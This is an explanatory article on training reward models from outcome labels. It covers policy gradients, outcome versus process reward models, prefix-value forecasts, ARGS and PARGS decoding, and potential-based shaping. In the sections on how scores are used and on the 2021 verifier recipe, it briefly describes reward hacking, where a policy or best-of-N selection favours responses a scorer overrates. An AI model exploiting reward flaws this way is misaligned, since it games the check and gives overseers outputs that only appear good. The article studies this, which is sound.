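# Training reward models from outcome labels: text generation versus classification

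## Outcome labels, and why generating text differs from classifying it

A reward model scores the output of another model, usually a language model, so that training or search can favour the better outputs. Developers use learned scores because much of what they want from a language model is hard to write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes the method as a response to such problems, where people cannot readily put their preferences into a formula but can still judge an example. People usually judge a finished text, which the language model wrote in hundreds or thousands of small steps, and in most cases nobody labelled the steps.

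### Writing and scoring a response

Language models write in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one. Given a prompt, such as a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The full text generated for the prompt is the response, and the part written so far is a prefix.

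Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has its own vocabulary for this loop. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, and here the policy is the language model itself. In the formulation of Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, the situation at any moment is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only at the end. Chance enters through the sampling of tokens alone, since appending a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens, the policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives the response the probability

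$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. Many implementations treat the whole response as a single action instead. The arithmetic is the same either way, because the probability of that one large action is the product above.

A verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether a response is correct, can score a finished response. A verifier for mathematics might extract the final number and compare it with a reference answer, a known good answer stored with the prompt. Where no such check exists, developers train a reward model, commonly a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a score.

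Scores have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a program samples N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The size of each score then matters too, and training can make the policy favor responses that the scores systematically overrate, a failure known as reward hacking.

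### What the label records

An outcome label is a judgement on a finished response, in its simplest form 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A response can usually be right without matching the reference answer exactly. For example, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines correctness by an equivalence that depends on the task, so "0.5" and "1/2" can both earn the full reward.

Other labels are numbers on a scale. A person may rate a response from 1 to 5, or a program may compute a measure of quality. One such measure is BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between a translation and a reference translation. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a translation system on BLEU in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*.

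A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt the judge chose. It does not show how good the chosen response is, since both may be excellent or both may be failures. Developers often convert ratings into preferences as well, and Lambert describes the usual practice as recording which response was rated higher but not by how much. A 5 against a 2 then gets the same label as a 5 against a 4. A right-or-wrong label, by contrast, can be assigned to a single response.

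All of these labels attach to the response as a whole. The label "wrong" on a forty-line proof does not locate the faulty line.

### One reward, spread over every token

The usual aim of reinforcement learning here is to raise the expected reward. For one prompt, with $R(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$, that quantity is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y),$$

a sum over every response the model could write. Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. The rewards do not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities contribute. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient back into an average over sampled responses, and the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

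$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

This is the policy gradient for a single terminal reward, and the basic algorithm that uses it is called REINFORCE. Each term in the inner sum is the direction that makes one token more likely at its position. The reward is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term equally. Suppose a 400-token solution makes a mistake at token 120, recovers, and ends with the right answer. Its reward of 1 multiplies all 400 terms, so the update reinforces the mistake with the same weight as the recovery.

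One standard refinement credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. It changes nothing here because the reward still to come is $R$ at every position. All intermediate rewards are zero, and language-model training normally does not discount later rewards.

Nor does it help to subtract a baseline, a typical reward against which to compare each response. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic, but it too is one number per response. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, computes for response $i$

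$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

as Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rewards as Labels*. If two responses in a group of eight are right, each token of those two receives a credit of about +1.73, and each token of the other six about −0.58. Algorithms such as PPO can give different tokens different credit, but they need a second network that predicts the expected reward from each prefix.

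Giving every token equal credit is correct on average. If the choice of some token has no bearing on success, the pushes on it from right and wrong responses cancel over enough samples. But equal credit also adds noise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes the high variance of REINFORCE's gradient estimates to this shared signal. *OPPO* (2026) makes the related point that constant credit spreads the randomness of the final reward over every position, including those that had no effect on it.

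How much this matters depends on the length of the response. Zhang calls the shared credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses. He puts the length at about 500 tokens for a grade-school mathematics problem, and at an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) attribute unstable and inefficient learning on long tasks to the single outcome reward.

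### Three classes and 10<sup>94</sup> texts

Classification fits the same scheme, with a response one step long. *SERA* (2026) treats image recognition this way. The image is the prompt, the policy samples a class label, and the reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the model is shown an image of a dog and gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the second class is "dog". The correct class is in the training data, so the reward of every possible output is known before the model produces one. The expected reward can therefore be calculated exactly, without sampling: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3.

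The gradient is also exact. The table shows it for the model's raw scores, which the model converts into the three probabilities. The table also shows the updates that REINFORCE would make from one sampled class without a baseline.

| Class | Probability | Reward | Exact gradient | Update if the sample is "dog" | Update if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.5 | 0 |
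| dog | 0.3 | 1 | +0.21 | +0.7 | 0 |
| horse | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sampled update is right on average, since 0.3 times the fifth column gives the fourth, but seven samples in ten leave the model unchanged. With a baseline, a wrong guess of "cat" would lower the probability of "cat", but it would still not show whether the answer was "dog" or "horse". Ordinary classifier training avoids this problem by maximising the logarithm of the correct class's probability, an objective called cross-entropy when written as a loss. Its gradient on this image is the fifth column every time.

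Learning theorists call the first kind of information full feedback and the second bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. "Sampled-output feedback" is a plainer name for the second. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for a learner that classifies a stream of examples chosen by an adversary. With $k$ possible labels, the best achievable number of mistakes under bandit feedback is at most of order $k$ times the number under full feedback, and for some problems it is that large. With two labels, the two kinds of feedback are equivalent, because learning that one label is wrong identifies the other as correct.

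That is a worst-case result, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar problem in practice. Its experiment trained an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the untrained model gave the right class a probability of about 0.001. Cross-entropy training improved steadily, while REINFORCE, which used only sampled classes and their rewards, was still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

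Part of that failure comes from the objective rather than the feedback. The gradient of a probability near 0.001 is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of its logarithm, so even an exactly computed expected reward would give a weak training signal on hard images. The paper's method uses the same samples as REINFORCE but averages over only the successful ones, which restores most of the weight that hard images lose. It came close to cross-entropy once it drew 1,024 or more samples per image. Sampled feedback could therefore replace full feedback, but this took roughly one sample per class.

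For text, no budget could cover every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, different 20-token responses. At 500 tokens there are about $10^{2349}$. The expected reward is still defined as a sum over all responses, but no computer can carry out that sum, and a label on one sampled response gives no direct information about any other. The policy learns about the others only because responses share parameters, so making one more likely also shifts the probability of similar ones.

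Reinforcement learning can work on language models because pretraining has already concentrated probability on sensible continuations, so some samples earn a reward from the outset. The ImageNet experimenters first trained even a small maze-solving model briefly on example solutions to make sure that it sometimes succeeded.

When a model generates text, a known reference answer still gives only partial feedback. If the answer to a problem is 42, the probability that the model gets it right is the total probability of every response that ends in 42, whatever its reasoning. The verifier can check any of these responses once the model has generated it, but nobody can list them all. In classification the correct label is itself the correct output, whereas here a vast number of outputs match the label and most of them are never seen.

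The word "classification" can be misleading here, because judging a finished response is also a classification problem, with two classes, right and wrong. Zhai and colleagues base a training method on this, using the verifier's verdicts as class labels instead of numerical rewards. But each label applies to a whole response, so all the tokens in a response still share one label.

In an early test of learning from sampled feedback on text, Sokolov and colleagues adapted a translation system from one kind of document to another. The learner received only the score of a translation it had sampled, never the reference. BLEU rose from 0.258 to 0.271, a little under half of the way to the 0.285 achieved by a system trained on the new kind of document. The task was much easier than open generation because the learner chose from a short list of candidates that an existing system had produced.

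Generating free text from outcome labels raises four difficulties that the three-class example does not have. Training has to assign credit within a sequence, because one label covers every token choice in it. Search and finer credit assignment need scores for unfinished text, but the label describes only the finished response. Many responses may be acceptable, so one that differs from the reference answer is not necessarily bad. Finally, the policy's outputs shift as it trains, so the reward model has to score text unlike the examples it learned from.

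## Training a reward model on labels for whole responses

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from outcome labels. In its basic form, it is a binary classifier that reads a prompt and a finished response and predicts the probability that the response is correct. Ordinary supervised learning is enough to train it to rank finished responses. Its scores for unfinished text need more careful interpretation, because their meaning depends on which texts the training loss covered.

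### A recipe from 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out a recipe that later ORMs still largely follow. The researchers, at OpenAI, hired people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The language models of the time could write fluent solutions to such problems, but one slip was usually enough to ruin the answer. The recipe has four steps:

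1. Fine-tune a language model, the policy, for two passes over 7,500 training problems and their written solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.
3. Train a second language model, for one pass over the labelled solutions, to predict the label.
4. For a new problem, use the scorer for best-of-N selection among 100 samples.

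Step 2 yields 750,000 labels without any human grading. The researchers stopped training the policy after two passes because further training made its samples more alike. Its single best guess kept improving, but fewer problems had at least one right answer among 100 attempts, which left a scorer with less to choose from.

The scorer, which the paper calls a verifier, starts as a copy of the trained policy. Its prediction is its raw score for a vocabulary token that ordinary text doesn't use, after a learned shift and rescaling. The researchers also kept training the scorer to predict the next token in solutions, which improved its rankings.

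They compared two versions. One makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. Let $z$ be the label, $T$ the number of tokens in the solution, and $v_\phi(x, y_{\le t})$ the predicted probability of success after the first $t$ tokens, where $\phi$ stands for the scorer's parameters. The cross-entropy loss for one solution is then

$$\ell_{\text{final}} = -\big[\, z \log v_\phi(x, y) + (1 - z)\log\big(1 - v_\phi(x, y)\big) \big].$$

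A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the solution is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. The other version makes a prediction after every token, and training compares each of them with the same label:

$$\ell_{\text{every}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, z \log v_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) + (1 - z)\log\big(1 - v_\phi(x, y_{\le t})\big) \big].$$

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for ORMs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025). Cobbe and colleagues mostly used the squared error $(v_\phi - z)^2$ instead, and found that the choice of loss made a negligible difference.

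The per-token scorer learned more slowly, since guessing an outcome from a few opening words is harder than judging a complete solution. But it ended up better, and was still improving late in training, when the single-prediction scorer had begun to overfit. The researchers suggest that predicting throughout the solution makes the model attend to the reasoning, whereas a single prediction lets it memorise which final answer belongs to which problem. Part of the advantage was protection against overfitting, since the single-prediction scorer reached a similar level when they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

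With the full training set, ranking let a 6-billion-parameter policy and a scorer of the same size slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The researchers estimated that the gain was roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the policy had to generate 100 solutions to each problem, and the scorer had to evaluate them all. With small training sets, ranking brought no benefit.

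Two further results suggest that the scorer's judgement was shallow. A large policy with a small scorer did much better than a small policy with a large scorer, which the researchers read as a sign that the scorer often relied on coarse cues. Accuracy also rose with the number of ranked solutions only up to about 400, then declined. Extra samples make it more likely that the set includes a good solution, but also a bad one that the scorer overrates. Best-of-N selection favours these overrated solutions, which is reward hacking without any training of the policy. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions helped, and the best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

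The labels also contain errors. Some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a check on the final answer labels them 1. The scorer does not always reproduce this mistake. In one example the researchers picked by hand, it gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a wrong explanation, although that score counts as an error when measured against the label.

### What a copied label teaches

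Copying one label to every token looks like a claim that each token of a correct solution was good. The loss does not use it that way. To see what it does, take a prompt $x$ and some prefix $p$. The policy can continue $p$ in many ways, and a fraction $q$ of those continuations end in a correct answer. A language model reads from left to right, so at the end of $p$ the scorer has seen nothing of what follows. It must make the same prediction, $v$, for all the solutions that begin with $p$. Their average loss at that position is

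$$L(v) = -\,q \log v - (1 - q) \log (1 - v), \qquad L'(v) = \frac{v - q}{v(1 - v)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $v$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $v = q$. Squared error has the same minimum, since its average is $(v - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$. With enough data and a flexible enough scorer, the prediction after each token therefore converges to

$$V^{\pi}(x, p) = \Pr(z = 1 \mid x,\, p,\ \text{remaining tokens sampled from } \pi).$$

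This is the prefix value, the chance that the policy $\pi$ succeeds if it carries on from $p$.

Suppose a problem asks what 60 pens cost if a pack of 12 costs $3. A policy writes that 60 divided by 12 is 6, then corrects the mistake and reaches $15 in one sample out of five. The tokens of the wrong division are labelled 1 in that sample and 0 in the other four. From these labels, the scorer learns to predict 0.2 for those tokens, which is the policy's probability of reaching the right answer after the mistake.

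A prefix value is therefore a forecast, and it can be higher or lower than the quality of the text would suggest. A correct opening gets a low value if it leads into algebra that the policy seldom finishes. An empty phrase near the end of a sound solution gets a high value, though it contributed nothing. Measuring a token's contribution would require comparing the values before and after it. The forecast also depends on the policy, since a stronger one would reach correct answers from more of the bad openings.

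The result holds only if the training solutions are an unedited sample from the policy. Discarding half of the wrong solutions to balance the classes raises $q$ and makes the scorer's predictions too high. Dividing each solution's loss by its length, which is common, gives short continuations extra weight and shifts the target towards their success rate. More important in practice, almost every prefix longer than a sentence or two occurs only once in the data, with a single label of 0 or 1. The scorer can therefore approximate $q$ only by generalising across similar prefixes, and the number of labelled responses this requires is a separate statistical question.

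At the last token, nothing remains to be sampled, so the target is the label, and any uncertainty in the final score comes from what the scorer failed to learn. As expected, the score in one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples starts out uncertain and rises through a correct solution. In another, it falls after the text gets a total wrong.

A forecast of this kind can save computation. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts the final outcome of an AI agent's run from the actions and observations so far. The training software can stop the run early and use the predicted reward in place of the real one.

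### Preference models and unfinished text

With preference labels, the usual practice is to train on whole responses only. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(y_w \mid x) - r(y_l \mid x)\big)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w \mid x) - r_\phi(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

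over pairs in which a judge preferred $y_w$. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model can minimise this loss and still give any score at all to a prefix. The reason is short. Only full responses enter the loss, so changing the model's output on a text that stops halfway leaves the loss exactly as it was. The same reasoning applies to the scorer of Cobbe and colleagues that predicts once, at the end.

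The theorem shows that training guarantees nothing about a network's outputs on prefixes. In practice, those outputs are not random, because a real network generalises from the full responses it was trained on.

This matters for a family of methods that steer a language model without retraining it. One of them is ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues, which asks a reward model about each candidate for the next token. In its sampling form, the method gives candidate $y_t$ the probability

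$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(\beta\, r_\phi(y_{\le t} \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The reward model has to score $y_{\le t}$, an unfinished text, although it learned only from finished ones.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, a reward model that gives every finished response its proper score and every prefix a score of 0. This model ranks finished responses perfectly and minimises the loss, but it can't guide the choice of tokens before the last position. If the frozen model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and both lead to prefixes with a score of 0, both probabilities are multiplied by $e^0 = 1$ and stay the same. This happens at every position until the last, when the rest of the text is already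 fixed. If the reward model had instead scored the second candidate's prefix one point higher, then with $\beta = 1$ the probabilities would have become 0.36 and 0.64.

Their remedy is to train on prefixes as well. For each length $i$, they add the loss

$$\mathcal{L}^{i} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w^{1:i} \mid x) - r_\phi(y_l^{1:i} \mid x)\big)\big],$$

in which $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of a response. The opening of the preferred response inherits the label "preferred", just as every token of a correct solution inherits the label 1. People could hardly compare two half-written texts, as the researchers concede, but nobody has to. They prove that, with unlimited data, $\sigma$ of the difference between two prefix scores equals the probability that a full response beginning with one prefix beats a full response beginning with the other. The score is again a forecast.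 It refers to the responses in the preference data, however, and these may come from a different writer than the model that the scores are steering.

The remedy also has a theoretical limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually aims for high reward without straying far from the reference model. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each full response by $\exp(\beta r)$. Sampling from it one token at a time requires summing over every possible completion at every step, which is infeasible except for very short texts. Rashid and colleagues replace the sum with one prefix score. They prove that the result is the ratio of two different ideal policies, one for prefixes of length $i$ and one for prefixes of length $i - 1$, and that it does not correspond to any single RLHF policy. The theorem does not bound how far the resulting text departs from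 the ideal, so support for the method comes from experiments.

The table gives average rewards from those experiments for summaries of Reddit posts and for responses to varied prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model for full responses scored both. PARGS is the prefix-trained method. Controlled decoding is an earlier method that trains a prefix scorer on rollouts, and DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs.

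| Method | Retrains the language model | Summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (top-k) | no | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | no | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | no | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, always taking the top token | no | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | no | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | no | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | yes | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | yes | 2.41 | not tested |

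ARGS always takes the top-scoring token, so its score of 1.57 on summaries is best compared with the 2.06 of PARGS in its greedy form. With sampling, PARGS scored about the same as PPO, with a standard error of about 0.2 on each figure. PARGS did not do as well on every task. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 as judge preferred PARGS to ARGS in 49% of cases, with 11% ties, but to DPO in only 27%, with 14% ties. In English–German translation, the unsteered model had a BLEU score of 31.7, which ARGS lowered to 29.4 and greedy PARGS raised to 33.2. With standard errors of about 3.5 points, these translation differences are only suggestive.

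Best-of-10 did better than PARGS on UltraFeedback and on dialogue. It uses the reward model to score only finished responses, which is what ordinary preference training prepares it for, but it has to generate ten responses instead of one. PARGS has to score ten candidates at each token. This scoring added 4.3 times the language model's own computation when the reward model was a little under half the language model's size, and 0.47 times when it was about 20 times smaller.

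### Step labels in mathematics

An outcome label does not show where an error occurred, so one alternative is to pay people to label each step. A process reward model (PRM) scores individual steps and was originally trained on these human labels.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), also from OpenAI, established the case for step labels by comparing a process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model (ORM). The solutions came from a fixed policy, GPT-4 before any RLHF, working on MATH, a dataset much harder than GSM8K. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and mostly stopped at the first wrong step. The PRM learned to predict these marks, and its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. The ORM followed the per-token method of Cobbe and colleagues,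 and its score was the prediction at the final token. It was trained on 100 new samples per problem, a training set about ten times as large as the PRM's.

When the PRM chose among 1,860 samples per problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as samples were added, while the PRM's held steady. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same kind of decline in accuracy beyond 400 samples.

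This comparison was confounded because the two models were trained on different solutions, and the PRM's training set favoured wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. The ORM's labels also included false positives. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They trained smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation, on identical sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem. For two groups of models, the large PRM replaced the human labellers. One group received its label for each step up to the first error, and the other received only its label for the whole solution, which was "correct" if every step passed. A third group received labels from the usual check of the final answer.

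Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checks. So part of the ORM's deficit in the main experiment came from false positives, which better outcome labels can remove. The rest came from outcome labels not showing where the error is. Both kinds of label indicate that every step of a correct solution is right, but only step labels locate the first error in an incorrect one. On hard problems, nearly every sample contains an error, so the label "wrong" gives the model little information.

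An earlier comparison on grade-school problems, by Uesato and colleagues in 2022, found that outcome labels and step labels led to about equal final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to scale. In their data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels worked better than outcome labels as the number of step labels grew.

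They also tested the large models on exams too recent to have been in the language model's training data. Each reward model chose among 100 samples.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
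| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every test. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting overall, but only because of its results on the AMC mathematics competitions. It did worse than majority voting on the three AP exams for American high-school students.

Later results in mathematics are consistent with this ranking and show that combining the two kinds of label can improve accuracy. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels to the step labels of an existing method raised its average best-of-N accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's own method of combining them reached 74.4%.

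A model trained on step labels does not necessarily judge steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examined where several published PRMs gave their lowest score, which usually decides a solution's rank. For four of them, that score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, so these models were largely grading the final answer, as an ORM does.

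### Other subjects and tool use

Outside mathematics, step labels have not reliably outperformed labels for whole responses. The results vary with the source of the labels, the length of the responses, and the method of combining step scores into a single score.

One problem with step labels is that they may not cover every domain where the PRM is used. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes a PRM whose step labels covered only mathematics. The researchers made these labels with rollouts, continuing each partial solution several times and counting how often it succeeded. With 64 samples per problem, the PRM beat the ORM on mathematics at every model size, but results in other domains were inconsistent. The smaller PRM beat the ORM on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and did worse than it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger PRM had the opposite results.

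In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied step labels for every subject and still found no advantage from them. They used ten-option multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, covering 14 subjects including law and health. They trained four kinds of reward model on the same base models. Two were classifiers, an ORM and a PRM. The other two were generative: they write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict, and the probability of "Yes" is the score.

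The classifier PRM beat the classifier ORM in mathematics with human step labels, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but the two were about equal across the 14 subjects. The generative ORM was the best of the four overall, and the generative PRM was not competitive. The pattern was the same for solutions written by four other language models.

However, the comparison changes both the subject matter and the source of the labels. People labeled the mathematics data, while another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labeled the data for the 14 subjects. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the classifier PRM deteriorated sharply. Noisy labels could therefore explain much of its lost advantage, and the study does not show how it would perform with careful human labels in law or medicine.

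The generative PRM had a different problem, which was that its training data included too few long solutions. Its training examples were checks written by a language model, and the researchers kept a check only if it agreed with the known labels. A check for the generative ORM had to get one verdict right, while a check for the generative PRM had to match the labels on every step up to the first error. Checks of long solutions rarely passed, which left the PRM with 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the ORM.

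Length also causes problems in scoring. If one low step score is enough to reject a solution, every added step is another chance to wrongly reject a correct one. A PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, would reject 18% of flawless 10-step solutions and 64% of flawless 50-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about the errors, a PRM's squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the bound for an ORM does not depend on length. Their data partly support this. When classifying single solutions, both PRMs were less accurate on longer ones. In best-of-N selection, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was clearly smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the classifier PRM's gain was almost unrelated to length (−0.06).

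PRMs also did badly on solutions that contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. These made up 15.3% of cases in a mathematics test set, and larger PRMs did worse on them than smaller ones. Lee and colleagues interpret these solutions as successful self-correction, which PRMs miss because their training stops at the first error. But a solution can also reach the right answer by luck after an error, and the test counts rejecting it as a mistake too. Lightman and colleagues would call these lucky solutions mislabelled. The ORM is right to accept them if only the answer matters, but rejecting them may be better if the reasoning has to be sound.

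When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step, the ORMs' accuracy dropped considerably. As Cobbe and colleagues had guessed, outcome labels had taught the ORMs to use the reasoning rather than just recognise familiar answers.

Step labels seem more useful for tasks in which a model calls tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. These tasks can take many actions, and *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone are often too sparse to guide them. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 485 questions that each require several tool calls. For training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted similar questions while GPT-4o checked each step and rewrote the bad ones. The reward models then chose among 30 attempts at each test question. On attempts by the original Llama model,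 the PRM's choice was right 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. On attempts by a fine-tuned version, the PRM reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM.

Two details of the design weaken the conclusion. First, the ORM did not learn from outcome labels in the usual sense. Its positive examples were runs that GPT-4o had corrected, and its negative examples were the uncorrected originals, whether or not their final answers were right. Second, the PRM's result depended on ranking each run by its single highest step score:

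| Rule for combining step scores | Accuracy of the chosen run |
|---|---|
| Highest | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The PRM would have finished far behind the ORM with any of the other rules, including the product that Lightman and colleagues used. According to Nath and colleagues, using the lowest or average score marks a run down for errors it later recovers from, and using the product favours short runs. The winning PRM used the highest score, which tends to fall on a late step, when the run's success or failure is fairly clear, so it was partly scoring outcomes. Finer labels did not help either. Separate labels for the parts of a step, without the tool's reply, gave 45.70%, compared with the 60.25% from one label for the whole step, including the reply.

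These comparisons all use reward models to choose among samples. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, but *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports one result in favour of step scores. Its agents analyse data by writing and running code. When step scores contributed to the reward, the agents reached 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, outperforming agents trained with outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards alone, the policy's choices became less varied and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, whereas adding step scores preserved more variety and the reward kept rising.

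A reward model can judge how a task was done without scoring each step. For agents that repair software, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores the completed run against a list of weighted criteria, using a model that learned from preferences between whole runs. Two failed repairs can then receive different scores, for example because one came closer to the faulty code, even though no step in either has its own label.

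## Rewarding each step by the change in predicted success

A step's incremental reward is the change in prefix value from just before the step to just after it. This change shows what the step contributed, which the prefix value alone does not show.

Suppose a response has $K$ steps. Let $V_0$ be the chance of success from the prompt alone, $V_k$ the prefix value after step $k$, and $V_K$ the actual reward $R$. The incremental reward for step $k$ is

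$$d_k = V_k - V_{k-1}.$$

For example, a policy might solve a word problem half the time. In one four-step solution, the first step sets up the right equation, which raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.60. The second step contains an arithmetic slip, and the chance falls to 0.20. The third corrects the slip, which raises the chance to 0.75, and the fourth states the right answer, which raises it to 1.00. The rewards for the four steps are the changes in this chance, +0.10, −0.40, +0.55 and +0.25. A single outcome reward would give all four steps the same credit, including the one with the slip.

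These increments add up to 0.50. Every intermediate value enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (R - V_{K-1}) = R - V_0.$$

This is called a telescoping sum. Any correct response to this prompt has a total reward of 0.50, and any wrong one has a total of −0.50, however many steps it has. Incremental rewards redistribute the outcome reward among the steps without adding to it. The total stays the same even if the intermediate values are badly wrong, because errors in them only move credit between steps.

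If the values are exact, the increments also average zero, because the chance of success at any point is the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by how often the policy takes that step. A step therefore earns a positive reward only if it leads to a higher chance of success than the policy's average next step, so the increment is an estimate of the step's advantage. The two are equal when the policy only generates text. When it uses tools, the increment also includes luck, such as what a search engine happened to return.

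### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for intermediate steps are risky in general, because a policy may learn to collect them and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the situation, known as a potential, and for each move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

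where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. Adding this term to the original reward does not change which policy is best.

For text, the reason is again a telescoping sum. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the prompt. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the sum is $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to prompt $x$, so adding it doesn't change how the responses rank by total reward. Raising the potential temporarily doesn't increase the total, because later drops in potential cancel the gain.

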